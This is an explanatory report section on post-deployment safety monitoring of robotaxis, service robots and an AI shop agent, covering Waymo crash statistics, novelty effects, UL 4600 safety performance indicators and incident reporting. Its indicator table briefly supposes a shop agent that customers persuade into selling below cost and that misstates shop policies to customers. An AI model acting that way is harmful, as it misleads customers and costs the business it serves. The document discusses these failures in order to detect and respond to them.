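An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The size of the benefit in a particular city is less certain. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the IIHS found a reduction of only 35% there, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix.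 The two sets of figures needn't match, because Waymo's cover only crashes with injuries, but a developer should be wary of quoting either as the benefit for one city.

The record is also good evidence about how the cars cope with the public, since it includes whatever pedestrians and other drivers did around them. But it only covers the public's behaviour up to June 2026, and doesn't show what would happen if more people stepped out in front of the cars. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 180, were rear-end collisions. The reduction for these was 48%, the smallest for any crash type in the analysis. Waymo doesn't separate the crashes in which its car was hit from those in which its car hit another vehicle. If people made the cars brake hard more often, the harm would probably appear as more rear-end collisions.

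The analysis counts only crashes, so it misses much of what can go wrong around a robotaxi. A Waymo that blocks an ambulance or strands its passengers appears only if a collision follows. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. This keeps the comparison with human drivers fair, because police records also leave out vehicles that contributed to a crash without being touched. But it would also exclude a case like the blocked ramp, if a robotaxi were blocking the ramp and another car hit the person who couldn't get past.

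The comparison excludes freeways. In November 2026 California pulled Waymo's cars off the state's freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, so a developer watching only the injury rate would have had no warning.

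Waymo also has not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. Even if there had been no fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the average on US roads.

A running total is also slow to show a change in the crash rate. Suppose a faulty update doubled the rate of injury crashes for the next 16 million miles. There would be about 11 more injury crashes, but the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Waymo uses its safety case, not the total, to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough. After release, it uses the record to check that process.

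### When people get bored

An AI system's record can improve without any change in the system, because people often test something new to see what it does and then lose interest, as Anthropic's employees did with the shop agent.

Suppose a robot in a shopping centre has 10,000 encounters a week. 2% of people meeting it for the first time block its path to see how it reacts, compared with 0.1% of people who have met it before.

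| Week | Encounters with first-time visitors | Times people block the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 200 |
| 4 | 50% | 105 |
| 12 | 10% | 29 |

If the developer changes the software in week 4, blockages will then fall by 72% even if the change has no effect. To find out whether it helped, the developer could leave half the robots on the old software, or introduce robots to several centres on different dates and compare the robots after the same number of weeks in use.

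In a second shopping centre, the robot will again meet 10,000 strangers in its first week, so its operators should expect 200 blockages rather than the 29 seen at the end of the pilot. The last weeks of a pilot are therefore a poor guide to a launch elsewhere. Even in the first centre, a new school year or the tourist season could make blockages frequent again.

Familiarity can also make people bolder. A shopper who gives the robot plenty of room in the first week may walk in front of it by the twelfth, because it has always stopped. A trial with newcomers won't show this, and a pilot will only if it lasts long enough. Play tends to fade, but behaviour that comes from trusting the robot may grow, so a developer who sees the numbers improve should look at the two separately.

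### Turning an assumption into an alarm

Because people's behaviour can change without warning, a developer needs to keep checking the assumptions in the safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires this. The slide set *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) lists questions to ask after launch, including whether those assumptions are true.

The standard's tool for this is the safety performance indicator. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the developer has to correct the argument or the machine. For example, a count of children near the robot becomes an indicator only when someone decides how many are too many and which claim that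 limit applies to.

Lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions, record harm after it happens, while leading indicators, such as the number of emergency stops, may warn of it beforehand. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, note that UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. The planned response to an indicator can be to slow the machines down for a larger safety margin, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet out of service.

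One leading indicator could come from Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *FRESHR-GSI*, who propose an index of how safe a person near a mobile robot is at each moment. For someone straight ahead, with distances in metres, it is:

index = (distance − stopping distance − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46)

The index is 1 or more if the robot could stop at least 3.7 metres from a person, and zero or less if it would come within 0.46 metres, which researchers regard as the person's intimate space. If a robot that brakes at 3 metres per second squared and a person approach each other at a combined 2 metres per second, the stopping distance is 0.67 metres, so the index is 0.27 when they are 2 metres apart and −0.04 when they are 1 metre apart. A developer could count how often the index falls below zero.

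For a group, the index stays close to the value for the person in most danger. An average would hide that person, since nine people at 1 and one at 0 average 0.9. However, the index covers only people the camera detects, so a robot could score as very safe even while endangering a child it failed to detect.

Setting a threshold means balancing false alarms against missed changes. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots has 20,000 encounters with people a week, and its safety case allows for an approach faster than 1.6 metres per second in 2 of every 10,000 encounters. At that rate, the developer should expect an average of four fast approaches a week, but the number will vary by chance.

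| Alarm goes off at | False alarms | Average time to notice that the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in a week | One every 9 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 10 in a week | One every 2 years or so | 3.5 weeks |

Staff may soon learn to ignore an alarm set at the lower threshold. An alarm set at the higher one will usually miss a doubled rate for a few weeks, but a tenfold rise would almost certainly trigger it in the first week. These figures again assume that encounters are independent. A single class of running schoolchildren could trigger either alarm, which the developer would probably also want to know about.

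ISO 31101 (ISO, 2023) is a standard for operators on managing the safety of services that robots provide. It applies in places with untrained people, such as airports, shopping centres and restaurants, and covers the safety of third parties as well as users. The operator plans safety measures, carries them out, checks the results, makes improvements and repeats the process. The standard doesn't cover the robot itself, so an operator that follows it still needs evidence that the robot is well designed.

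The table gives possible indicators for a delivery robot and an agent that runs a shop. The thresholds are examples, and a developer would have to derive real ones from its own safety case.

| System | Assumption | What to measure | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | People seldom approach faster than 1.6 metres per second | Faster approaches across the fleet | 10 in a week | Slow the robots down where it happens |
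| Delivery robot | Nobody holds a robot on a kerb ramp for long | Stops on ramps of more than 8 seconds | 1 | Use a route with a second ramp |
| Delivery robot | People push harder than the tested force at most once a year | Harder pushes across the fleet | 4 in a year | Withdraw robots from the places concerned and redesign the base |
| Shop agent | Few refund requests are false | False requests in a random sample of 100 | 14 | Have staff check every request |
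| Shop agent | Customers seldom talk the agent into selling at a loss | Sales below cost that the checkout blocks | 5 in a day | Have staff approve all discounts |
| Shop agent | The agent seldom misstates the shop's policies | Errors in 200 sampled conversations | 1 | Honour the promise and restrict the agent to approved wording |

The threshold for refunds comes from the costs given in an earlier section. If checking a request costs $2 and paying a false one costs $15, checking every request is worthwhile once more than 2 in 15, or about 13%, are false. The blocked sales cost the shop nothing, but they are an early warning that customers have found a way to persuade the agent and may next try it on something the checkout doesn't control.

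An indicator can stay below its threshold while the claim is false, because it measures only part of what the claim covers. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If somebody gets hurt and no leading indicator had crossed its threshold, the developer was measuring the wrong things. If an alarm did go off but staff had no time to act, the developer was measuring too slowly. The developer also has to review the indicators after each retraining, since the new model may fail in ways that the existing indicators don't measure.

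### Who sees the reports

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash figures because US companies must report driverless-car crashes, even minor ones, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted. Even so, Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, found such data much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Small changes to a form can also make checking harder. From June to September 2025, NHTSA's reports had no field for the postcode, which researchers need to compare neighbourhoods.

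Other harms, such as a wheelchair user having to turn back, leave fewer public records. If a shop's agent makes a false promise, perhaps only the customer who believed it will find out.

A company's own log is also incomplete, because the machine records only what its software recognises. When the experts put out 23 pieces of litter for one run, the park robot logged 219 collected items. Most were cigarette ends already on the grass, but the software had also counted rotten leaves as cigarette ends. A log of near misses could have similar errors, and would omit anyone the sensors did not detect. Bystanders can fill some of these gaps if the robot carries a telephone number and someone answers the calls.

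In its introduction to ISO 31101, ISO expects operators to pass safety information from actual use back to the company that supplied the robot. Suppose 20 shopping centres use the same model, and in one month children at each centre trap the robot against a wall once. Each operator sees a single odd incident, but if they all report it, the manufacturer sees 20 and can tell that the trick is spreading.

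Full publication is risky because a detailed account of how to trap a robot also teaches people to do it. A developer could publish the number of incidents and who was harmed, and share the method only with regulators and other companies whose machines have the same weakness. Before launch, it should also tell the regulator the thresholds at which it will withdraw its robots. Otherwise, a company that crosses a threshold can quietly raise it instead of withdrawing them.
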